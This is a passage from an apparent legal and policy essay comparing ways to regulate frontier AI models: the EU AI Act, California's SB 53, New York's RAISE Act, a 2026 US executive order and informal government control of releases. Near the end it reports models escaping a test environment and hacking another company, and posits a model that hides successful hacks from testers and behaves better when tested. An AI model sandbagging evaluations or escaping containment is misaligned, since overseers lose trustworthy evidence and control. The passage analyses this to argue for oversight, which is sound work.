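- keep technical documentation, including test results, for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models;
- give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
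- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including owners' requests to keep their work out of training;
- publish a summary of the content used in training.

The first two duties do not apply to a model that anyone may freely use, change and redistribute, provided the developer also publishes its weights and architecture. That exemption ends if the model poses what the act calls systemic risk.

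### Systemic risk and the compute presumption

A model belongs in the stricter class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The standard therefore rises as those models improve. Because capability is hard to measure, the act also presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission estimated in an early explanation that training on this scale cost tens of millions of euros.

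A common rule of thumb gives the number of operations as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024 with 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

So the EU presumes that Llama 3.1 poses systemic risk, although newer models have long overtaken it.

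A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include the number of business customers in the EU, and can change the threshold without new legislation. These powers partly answer the complaint that compute is a crude measure. A small model trained only to recognise warships would still fall outside the chapter, which is meant only for general-purpose models.

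Providers in the stricter class must also test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The security duty addresses Aschenbrenner's worry about stolen weights without restricting who may buy access.

The act leaves the details of testing to a code of practice that companies can follow to show compliance. Most leading American developers signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not follow the code has to show the Commission that it complies in some other way.

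### Enforcement after the 2026 amendments

The duties on models began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026). Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission alone enforces this part of the act. It can demand documents, and if those are not enough, it can test a model through an API or ask for the source code. A panel of independent scientists can alert it to a dangerous model. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine a company just for refusing a request for information. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €50 billion could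 owe €1.5 billion.

The Commission may have too few staff to use these powers well. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's model evaluation unit has 36 staff. They have to judge the safety work of companies with thousands of employees, though the act lets the Commission hire outside experts.

Parliament and the national governments amended the act in July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the postponement of duties for high-risk uses the most important change. An independent online guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, puts the delay at 16 months, to December 2027, for listed uses such as recruitment. For AI in products such as medical devices, the delay is 12 months, to August 2028. The amendments also ban systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people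 without their consent, from December 2026.

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" because they only postpone the demands on high-risk systems, which remain excessive. The official reasons, given in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), are that technical standards were late and national governments had been slow to set up the bodies that would check compliance.

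The EU's rules for models took effect on schedule, but it had to delay its rules for uses. This is awkward for people who want to regulate only uses. Regulating uses means writing standards for exam marking, credit scoring and robotic surgery, and finding officials in 27 countries to apply them, whereas one office can supervise the few dozen companies covered by the rules for models. American agencies would have a head start, because many already supervise particular industries, but they would still need to learn how AI fails in each one.

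### Military and national-security uses

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems that companies supply or governments use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It also leaves each member state's responsibility for national security unchanged. A targeting system that a defence company builds for the French army is therefore outside the act, even though it is far more likely to kill someone than an exam-marking program is.

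The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If a developer sells the same model to an army and a hospital, the hospital's system and the model on the civilian market remain covered, and the developer keeps its duties for both.

The exclusion also refers to AI "systems", while the chapter on general-purpose AI refers to "models". The act defines these terms separately, so a developer that supplied a model only to defence ministries could not rely on the exclusion's plain wording. It would probably still be exempt, because the act does not apply to matters outside EU law and a court would see little sense in exempting a weapon system while regulating the model inside it. More importantly, the exclusion leaves Europe's general-purpose category without a rule for the uses that most concern supporters of the weapon label. European governments have to deal with those uses through export control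 and defence law, as the United States does.

### California and New York

Two American states have passed laws that resemble the upper tier of the EU's rules. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. A year earlier he had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, partly because it applied to large models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

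| | EU, systemic-risk models | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations |
| Companies with the full duties | Any provider on the EU market | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Time to report a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if it threatens life | 72 hours |
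| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These risks include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model escaping its developer's control. The developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model, and the law protects employees who disclose serious dangers.

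California has each developer write its own safety framework instead of setting the standard itself. The state attorney general can seek penalties if the developer breaks its promises or makes false statements about its risks. This is close to consumer law, except that a developer cannot avoid liability by promising nothing. The EU goes further by requiring developers to reduce systemic risks, and the Commission can find that they have not done enough.

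The original RAISE bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but legislators dropped that clause in the final deal. Compared with SB 53, New York mainly adds a shorter reporting deadline and a new office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. A company that already complies with SB 53 would have little extra work, which weakens the industry's complaint about a patchwork of state laws, at least for frontier safety. The complaint has more force for the many state laws on hiring, chatbots and faked images.

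### The federal effort to displace state law

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the clause in July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump, by executive order, directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and told officials to withhold some broadband money from states with laws they considered onerous.

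An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Federal law overrides state law through a statute, or a regulation that a statute authorises. Without either, the task force has to rely mainly on the Constitution. It could argue that SB 53 burdens trade between states, since most of a developer's customers live outside California. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it rejected a challenge to California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, even though almost all of the pork came from other states.

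A developer might have a stronger argument under the First Amendment. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation. SB 53 also compels companies to publish statements, but those statements concern the safety of their own products, and courts give states more leeway to require that kind of disclosure.

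Congress could settle the matter, and the bipartisan draft that Pillsbury reported would temporarily suspend some state AI laws. Whether such a bill fits use-based regulation depends on its wording. One nationwide rule for models would suit a technology that companies sell in every state. But a bill that also blocked suits like the attorneys general's would remove the ordinary law that the use-based position relies on. The 2025 House text mostly spared general laws that treat AI like comparable technology. A bill that suspended SB 53 and the RAISE Act without a federal replacement would leave developers with few binding safety duties in the United States, because the review under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary.

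### Whether a model is a good thing to regulate

Wang and colleagues argue that generality makes a model a poor target for regulation. Hiring and credit-scoring software both make decisions about people, so one set of rules on discrimination can cover both. A general model, however, might be used to write children's stories and to check computer code. Those uses share only technical features, such as the model's size, from which a regulator can learn little about the danger of either. Rules for general models therefore tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

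Testing has the same problem. An examiner can compare a credit model's predictions with what borrowers later did. But a general model has no single task, its scores on standard tests are often a poor guide to how it performs in real work, and a customer can change its behaviour with new instructions or further training. Wang and colleagues fault California's vetoed SB 1047 for asking developers to judge before release whether a model could cause critical harm, when the harm depends partly on what users and companies do with the model.

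They also warn that companies will redesign their products to fall outside a technical definition. For example, European law on genetically modified crops covered plants made with recombinant DNA. Seed companies responded by using chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, a method that may carry equal or greater risks.

This argument is convincing against general quality rules for models, because no test of Claude could establish that it is fair in every country's hiring market. But some abilities are dangerous in almost any setting. The AI Security Institute did not need to know who would use GPT-6.2 Astra, or in what industry, to learn that it could break into a hardened network. The EU's upper tier and SB 53 both focus on these risks, and neither certifies a model for every use.

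Wang and colleagues accept rules aimed at a technology when rules on uses are impractical, the danger is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of the rule outweigh its drawbacks. They do not want to excuse developers from responsibility, and they give catastrophic harm as a reason to act in advance. Even then, they want regulators to look for other points where they can stop an attack. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon still needs materials and a laboratory, so screening orders for synthetic DNA may do more good than another test of the model. Their disagreement with the EU is therefore mostly about compute thresholds and how often to use them.

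### Dangers before deployment

A rule about uses normally takes effect when someone uses a product, but some of the most serious dangers could arise earlier. A spy might steal the weights during training, or a developer's staff might give an unreleased model access to systems it could damage. Medical and banking regulators have no authority over either event. Tort law would apply if the model injured someone, but a lawsuit is a poor remedy for a loss no company could afford to repay.

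The EU's rules only partly cover the period before a model is released. Stan describes the Commission as able to evaluate models before release, but the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that models still in research or prototyping also fall outside the act's definition of a general-purpose AI model. However, a provider may have to notify the Commission while a model is still in training, and its duty to reduce systemic risk covers risks from development. A company that plans to sell a model in Europe therefore has to prepare early, while one that keeps its best model for its own research probably has very few obligations to the Commission.

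SB 53 does better on internal use. It requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. But it does not require the state to approve that use, and the theft of a model's weights counts as a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign government stole the weights and no one was killed or injured as a result, the developer would have no duty under that clause to tell California.

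Supporters of use-based regulation can reply that other laws forbid theft and hacking, and that developers already have strong commercial reasons to guard their weights. Those reasons are real, but they reflect the company's own potential losses, which may be far smaller than the harm a stolen model could do to everyone else. This gap is a good reason not to rely on use rules alone. It supports adding a small set of duties on security, internal use and incident reporting that begin during training, alongside separate rules for hospitals, banks and employers.

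## Who decides when a model is released

In 2026 no US statute required a developer to get permission before releasing a frontier model. But federal officials influenced when some of the most capable models came out and who could use them first, mostly through requests that the developers accepted. The dispute is over whether the developers could have refused them.

### The text of Executive Order 14409

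In May 2026, before President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, several large companies agreed to share unreleased models with the government for national-security checks. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported that officials were not blocking releases at that point.

The order gave several agencies 60 days to build a more formal process. They had to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a model has crossed the threshold and become a covered frontier model. Since the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, a model that was very good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

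The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can use it to ask whether a model meets the threshold, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences before attackers get similar tools.

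Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order's 30-day period ends when the first partners receive the model, although some press reports described a 30-day review before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on October 1, the government could have it from September 1, but the order sets no date by which everyone else must get it. The article warns that a model might therefore stay with the government and a few partners indefinitely. That is unlikely for a commercial product, because the developer would give up most of its revenue, but access could plausibly be limited to them for several months.

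Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it may be read to "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer is narrower than it seems, because it only prevents officials from using section 3 as the legal basis for a licence. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies have under other laws, and Commerce used one of them ten days later for the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models. The two orders were compatible as written, but Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) concluded that the administration had disclaimed a licensing regime and then "moved to do exactly that".

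A developer could not have gone to court to enforce the disclaimer either, because section 5 also provides that the order creates no enforceable rights. Trump gave up little by including the disclaimer, since the order cites no statute on AI and Just Security argues that courts would quickly have blocked a mandatory permit without such a statute.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, suggested on June 16 that the ban on foreign users of Fable 5 might indicate how the administration would regulate AI. Ten days later, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, but only as a limited preview.

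OpenAI said it had shown officials the new models before the launch and, at their request, was starting with a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". It said this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from ordinary users and from people defending computer networks. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the change "bad news" in a public post and said the company had planned an open launch.

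According to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026), Altman described the arrangement in stronger terms in a memo to his staff, telling them that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI's public statement is consistent with the company choosing its own partners and sending officials the list, but the memo describes officials as able to reject names on that list.

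NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026) reported that officials considered GPT-5.6 roughly as capable as the two Claude models Commerce had restricted. That would explain the request, but officials had no agreed way to compare the models. The benchmark and the framework were not due until August 1, and the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) noted in July that the government had published no procedures, standards or definitions. So officials limited the release of GPT-5.6 outside the process promised in Trump's order, before anyone could officially classify it as a covered frontier model.

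On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, technology policy specialist Adam Conner quotes that report as proof that government approval had become normal practice. The restriction had lasted 12 days, compared with 18 days for the shutdown of Fable 5.

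Soon afterwards, on July 17, CNBC reported that the administration had taken over choosing early users for both companies, citing two unnamed people (relayed in Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). Until then, Anthropic had picked the organisations that could use its Mythos model through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had run a similar programme called Daybreak. Quartz (2026) describes the new body, Gold Eagle, as a central clearinghouse with authority to decide which partners join a rollout.

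The report is plausible, although its unnamed sources are weaker evidence than a company's own statement. Commerce had already attached a list of approved Mythos 5 users to its second letter to Anthropic in June. But Commerce had a formal order in force then, whereas Gold Eagle has no publicly known power to make a developer refuse a customer.

### The August framework

On August 4, officials presented the finished framework at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. The companies agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026), but the administration decided not to publish it. The public therefore does not know the thresholds or the names of the trusted partners.

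Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that under the framework, companies can submit closed models, whose weights they keep to themselves, for the government to review on agreed security terms. The framework states that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting open models after their release. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in the article, calls it a "pre-release cooperation mechanism" that was never meant to deal with Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen.

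From a safety point of view, it is strange that officials review models that a provider could quickly switch off but not models with published weights, which nobody can recall. A voluntary scheme could hardly cover Chinese developers, who have no reason to seek Washington's approval. But an American developer may now be able to avoid a staged release by publishing its model's weights, though this would be costly because anyone could then sell access to the same model. The words "once released" would still allow officials to ask an American developer to delay publication.

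Companies that attended the early briefings still did not know how long a review would take, who would carry it out, or what the government hoped to learn, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Smaller and open-source developers knew even less, since the White House mostly left them out of the preview. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) describes a September letter in which more than 25 groups from the left and right asked for the framework to be published. In October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

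These gaps affect a developer's freedom to release a model. A company that does not know the threshold cannot tell whether its model has crossed it, so it does not know whether releasing the model without a review would look like defiance. Tech Policy Press suggests a sensible compromise in which officials would keep the hacking tests secret but publish a rough measure of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. The published measure would have to change often, but developers could at least plan around it.

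### GPT-6 Astra and later releases

The next important release gives more support to the White House's account. On August 7 OpenAI said it was slowing work on its upcoming Astra model, which might have reached the "Critical" cyber level in its Preparedness Framework. That safety policy, first published in 2023, required stronger safeguards for such a model. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay.

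OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused certain training runs for two weeks, including some for Astra, after some of its other models escaped from a test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. During the pause, OpenAI isolated its training systems and added monitoring. It held back one large run until August 28. It then tested how well Astra refused harmful requests for help with hacking. In one set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the attempts, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's account does not suggest that the government ordered any of these steps.

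The government reviewed GPT-6 Astra through a voluntary process. Altman said OpenAI "of course" took part and called the process productive, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). OpenAI released the model on September 3, first to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak. It promised paying customers access within days but kept the strongest hacking functions for a small group of testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

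OpenAI had already lobbied for compulsory testing and had its own reasons to cooperate, so its "Of course" does not necessarily mean that it saw no real choice. CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026) reports that in June the company proposed that Congress require government tests of the most capable models before release, but not let the regulator decide whether a company may release them. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted a civilian body, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to do the testing instead of the NSA. Its objection in June was to official control over its customers.

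Later cases add little evidence about who decides. TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (2026) reported another withdrawn release on September 29. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, but public reports do not show whether the government reviewed them first. Organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply to use Mythos 5.2, according to the company's announcement, but it is unclear whether officials have any say in which applications succeed.

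### Whether this is licensing in fact

Conner argues that the administration has built a licensing system without Congress. He writes that officials set the standards, decide who gets early access and tell companies when they may release a model, and that these steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. He thinks OpenAI must have noticed what happened to Anthropic, and that the export order was an implicit threat to every later model. He accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and even that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

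He fears that this power will be used in secret. An administration could name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while clearing a rival's. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, has a similar worry. It argues that if government approval is the only barrier to a developer's revenue, officials can demand concessions, including over what models output.

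The White House replies that participation is voluntary and that it does not approve private releases. This is correct as a description of the law. No published rule made it illegal for OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, and nobody has identified a penalty in the August framework for not participating.

But a licensing system can exist in practice if a company expects punishment for acting without permission. The best evidence that OpenAI had reason to expect punishment comes from the government's side. David Sacks said the export order followed Anthropic's refusal to fix or withdraw Fable 5. OpenAI received its request two weeks after that order, while both Claude models were still unavailable to the public. Officials would not have needed to mention export controls for OpenAI to think of them. Both companies also hoped to sell shares to the public, and a sudden worldwide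 shutdown would have alarmed investors.

Conner therefore has the better argument about GPT-5.6. His case is weaker for Astra, because OpenAI's own policy explains the delay and the company says it valued the review. The evidence supports the claim that officials used an unspoken threat to control one release, and perhaps also the choice of early customers for others. It does not yet show that a system of control covers every frontier model.

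Just Security's article offers a different explanation, that the developers cooperate because they benefit. The largest companies helped design the framework, and official approval makes them look responsible while smaller competitors struggle to become trusted partners. If this is right, the harm falls more on startups and customers not on the list than on OpenAI. Both explanations can be true, since a company may dislike a restriction and still prefer it to open competition. But Altman's complaints about the GPT-5.6 launch are hard to explain if OpenAI wanted that restriction.

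Courts have dealt with official requests of this kind before. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for the young and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission had no power to ban a book, but the Supreme Court held that the distributors had not withdrawn the titles voluntarily. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court asked whether an official's conduct, in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of adverse government action. Both cases concerned speech, so a developer relying on them would also have to persuade a judge that releasing a model is protected expression, which is unsettled.

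The test is useful even outside a courtroom, because it shows which facts would decide the dispute:

- **The messages of June 2026.** If officials mentioned export controls, contracts or investigations when they asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, the request was a threat. If they offered only technical concerns and accepted that the company might say no, the White House's account is much stronger.
- **A refusal.** No developer is publicly known to have released a covered frontier model over an official objection. One that did so without suffering for it would do more for the White House's case than any statement.
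- **The partner lists.** Drafts would show whether officials removed names that a developer wanted to keep, and whether the developer could overrule them.
- **The framework itself.** Its text would show what happens if the 30 days pass without an answer. In a voluntary system, the developer could simply go ahead.

The government holds most of these records, and the companies have copies of some. A congressional committee could demand them, and Conner has called for hearings.

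### What a developer could refuse and appeal

Under the three legal categories, the developer's freedom would depend on published rules rather than on what officials might do next. The table compares the categories with the 2026 framework.

| Rules | Release without approval | Refusing a customer | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon: Munitions List | Only where no export or defense service is involved | Allowed | Reconsideration by the State Department; very little court review |
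| Dual-use export rules | Allowed unless a list entry or letter requires a licence | Allowed | Within Commerce; courts only if it exceeded its authority or violated the Constitution |
| Utility: federal charter | Not allowed | Depends on the charter's terms | Depends on the statute, but normally a federal court |
| Utility: equal-treatment rule | Allowed | Only on grounds that apply to everyone | Normally a federal court |
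| General-purpose: EU AI Act | Allowed if the provider meets its duties | Allowed | EU courts |
| General-purpose: California's SB 53 | Allowed once the developer publishes its safety report | Allowed | The state must sue to obtain a penalty |
| 2026 voluntary framework | Allowed on paper | Allowed on paper | None known |

Weapons law would require approval for almost any release that reaches foreign users, but it leaves the developer free to refuse customers. The Defense Production Act could take away that freedom. Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic, but the threat concerned the terms of supply to the Pentagon, and carrying it out would not have given him authority over when the company released a model to the public.

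Dual-use law gives a company slightly more procedural protection than the voluntary framework does. Commerce must normally decide a licence application, or refer it to the president, within 90 days, but it can pause the deadline while it waits for information. A company can appeal most refusals to the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security. That official has little independence from the people who made the decision, but the company does get a written answer.

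A utility regulator usually has to hold a proceeding, explain its decision and defend the record in court. This process protects developers well against arbitrary treatment, but it is slow. A charter system that took nine months to approve each model would delay releases far more than anything officials did in 2026. An equal-treatment rule would cause less delay, but it could affect staged releases, because giving a model to a few favoured companies first is a form of discrimination. A developer could probably justify a security-based preview if any qualified defender could apply, but would have more trouble justifying a list that officials had secretly helped to choose.

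Under the general-purpose rules, the company decides when to release a model and is held responsible afterwards. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. A provider whose model the Commission has designated as posing systemic risk can ask for a reassessment after six months. The weakness of leaving the timing to the company is that officials may learn of a serious danger only after the model is on sale, which the government review of Astra was meant to prevent.

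The voluntary framework formally gives developers the most freedom, but it also protects them least if officials abuse it. Federal courts generally review an agency's action only if it is final and has legal consequences, and a request has none. Legion LegalTech, the software company that sued over the loss of Fable 5, could at least cite a letter that Lutnick had signed. A customer shut out of the GPT-5.6 preview had no order to challenge, only OpenAI's decision to agree to the government's request. A developer that wanted a judge to rule on the government's power over releases would probably have to refuse a request, launch the model and wait for officials to respond with a formal order.

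## What safety duties each category would impose

A government can have the power to stop a model's release without telling the developer how safe the model must be. Arms and export law control who receives an item, the Defense Production Act controls whose orders are filled first, and utility law mainly controls price and service. Duties to make dangerous things safe come mostly from other statutes, which Congress wrote for reactors, pathogens and military equipment.

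### Rules on buyers, supply and service

Classifying a product as a weapon implies little about the safety duties its maker will have. A manufacturer needs the State Department's approval to export a machine gun, for example, but Congress left firearms out of the Consumer Product Safety Act, so the agency that enforces the Act cannot recall a faulty rifle. A frontier model on the Munitions List would be in much the same position. Officials would consider whether a foreign buyer should have it, but would have little reason to check whether it deceives the people who test it.

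Licensing officials can demand safety indirectly by attaching conditions to a licence. Lutnick came close to this when he cited Mythos 5's safeguards as his reason for letting trusted partners use it again. But he published no standard, so other developers could not tell what would have satisfied him.

The Defense Production Act may even weaken a developer's reasons to be careful, because section 707 protects companies from liability for damages that result from complying with an order under the act. During the Vietnam War, the government ordered chemical companies to produce the herbicide Agent Orange, and the companies later settled with veterans who blamed it for their illnesses. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court refused to make the government reimburse the companies for the settlement, but it described section 707 as a defence to liability. A developer forced to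 supply a model to the army could try that defence if the model failed.

Utility law does more for safety. New York, for example, requires electricity companies to provide service that is "safe and adequate", and federal rules require the operators of the main power grid to defend it against cyberattack. These duties protect customers, people who live near the equipment, and the supply itself. They were not written for a service whose danger is what customers do with it, so a chatbot could meet a reliability standard even if it answered every question about hacking.

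### Reactors, pathogens and weapons

Before a company can run a nuclear power reactor, it must show the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) how the plant would behave in a long list of accidents. The commission grants a licence only if it finds that the public would have adequate protection. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), the D.C. Circuit held that the commission may not consider cost when it decides how much protection is adequate. Once the plant is licensed, its owner needs permission for any change that would increase the risk more than minimally.

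Since the late 1970s the NRC has also stationed resident inspectors at the plants. They can go almost anywhere on site without notice, and they move on after a few years so that they do not grow too close to the staff. The commission can shut a plant down, as it did at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987 after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty.

The Department of Energy, which owns the nuclear weapons laboratories, sorts its nuclear facilities into three hazard categories, mostly by how much radioactive material they hold. The contractor that runs a facility must write a safety analysis, and the department must approve it.

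Laboratories that handle germs use four biosafety levels. Students can work with harmless bacteria on an open bench at level 1, while researchers who study Ebola at level 4 wear suits with their own air supply or work through sealed cabinets. The federal manual that defines the levels is advisory, but the select agent rules, which cover several dozen of the most dangerous germs and toxins, are binding. A laboratory that wants to keep anthrax must register, put its staff through FBI checks, follow a biosafety plan, admit inspectors, and report any theft, loss or release. Anthropic borrowed the idea of levels for its 2023 safety policy, but the company defined both the levels and the safeguards itself.

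The government inspects and tests the military equipment it buys. The Defense Contract Management Agency stations staff in contractors' factories. A major weapons programme may not go beyond low-rate production until the military has tested the weapon under realistic conditions and Congress has received a report from the Pentagon's independent test director. Even a damning report need not stop the programme, because the director only advises. The limit on early production is also loose. Lockheed Martin had built about 1,000 F-35 fighters before the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024.

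These testing rules apply to the largest programmes. Anthropic's $200 million agreement with the Pentagon was well below that size.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a short policy document published in November 2026 without a named author, combines elements of all three regimes. Under its plan, the federal standards institute NIST, the national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would publish AI hazard levels within six months, each with required safeguards. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to facilities and models, and review the safeguards during development. AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions would need a documented risk assessment and independent tests before use.

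Unlike the weapon and utility labels, the plan requires stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. But it does not specify whether an examiner could stop a release, and it describes penalties only in its part on defense AI. The scale would also be harder to build than the ones it copies. An inspector can measure how much plutonium is in a building, and a germ's effects are fairly well known. But a model's abilities are only revealed through testing, and a customer with better tools may find abilities that the examiner missed.

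### The government contractor defense

Another criticism in the framework is that legal protections designed for military equipment can shield AI companies when their models fail. This refers to the government contractor defense, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia. The co-pilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned. His father argued that Boyle could not get out because the escape hatch opened outwards, against the pressure of the water, and a jury awarded $725,000 against the manufacturer.

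By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that a military supplier is not liable under state law for a defective design if it meets three conditions:

- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them;
- the supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

The Court added the last condition because suppliers would otherwise have had a reason to withhold information about risks. But it covers only dangers the supplier actually knew about. A developer that never looked for a danger has nothing to disclose, so the defense gives developers some incentive not to look.

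The defense would probably not protect a developer that sold the military its ordinary commercial model. The Court gave the example of an official who orders stock helicopters by model number, and said the government has no real interest in how their hatches open. The defense is more likely to cover a model retrained for the Pentagon, though it is hard to write "reasonably precise" specifications for something whose behaviour its makers cannot fully predict. The framework therefore somewhat overstates the problem for the products developers mostly sell.

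It objects that companies escape liability for risks they "should have anticipated", but it would penalise only those that knowingly conceal a risk, recklessly disregard warning signs or misrepresent their systems. A merely careless developer could still use the defense.

### A model that finds flaws and deceives its testers

Suppose a developer has trained a model that can find serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software. In some hacking tests the model succeeds but reports that it failed, and the testers discover this only when they read the server logs. The developer wants to sell hosted access in the United States and abroad.

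| Rules | What triggers review | Who tests | What must be fixed | Who may stop deployment | What no rule covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon: Munitions List | A State Department listing | Nobody has to | Nothing in the model | State, for exports and defense services | Most American customers; the deception |
| Weapon: military purchase | A Pentagon contract | The developer and military testers | Whatever the contract requires | The Pentagon, for its own use | Civilian sales |
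| Dual-use export rules | A list entry or letter | Nobody has to | Only what a licence condition demands | Commerce, for exports | American customers; usually the deception |
| Defense Production Act | A government order | Nobody has to | Nothing | Nobody | Both dangers |
| Utility: equal-treatment rule | A customer's complaint | Nobody has to | Unfair terms | Nobody, on safety grounds | Both dangers |
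| Utility: federal charter | An application to release | The government | Whatever fails the tests | The chartering agency | Dangers the tests miss |
| General-purpose: EU AI Act | High capability or compute | The developer, and the Commission if it chooses | Systemic risks | The Commission, within the EU | Models kept for research |
| General-purpose: SB 53 | Compute and company revenue | The developer | Whatever its own framework promises | Nobody | Dangers its framework handles badly |
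| Nuclear-style licensing | The hazard level | The developer and federal examiners | Any missing safeguard | The licensing agency | Abilities the model hides |

Most of these rules would make the model's hacking ability some official's concern, though sometimes only an export official's. Few of them cover its deception, which may be the worse problem because it makes the evidence about the model's other abilities and behavior unreliable. If the model hides what it can do, its test scores will be too low, and officials may put it in the wrong hazard category. A compute threshold is a crude measure, but the model cannot influence it.

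An AI model, unlike a reactor or a germ, may learn during training to behave better when it is being tested. A regulator would therefore have to monitor the model in ordinary use and read its logs, as well as test it before release. Volkswagen's diesel cars presented a similar problem. The company's engineers had programmed them to recognise an official emissions test and clean up the exhaust while the test lasted. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

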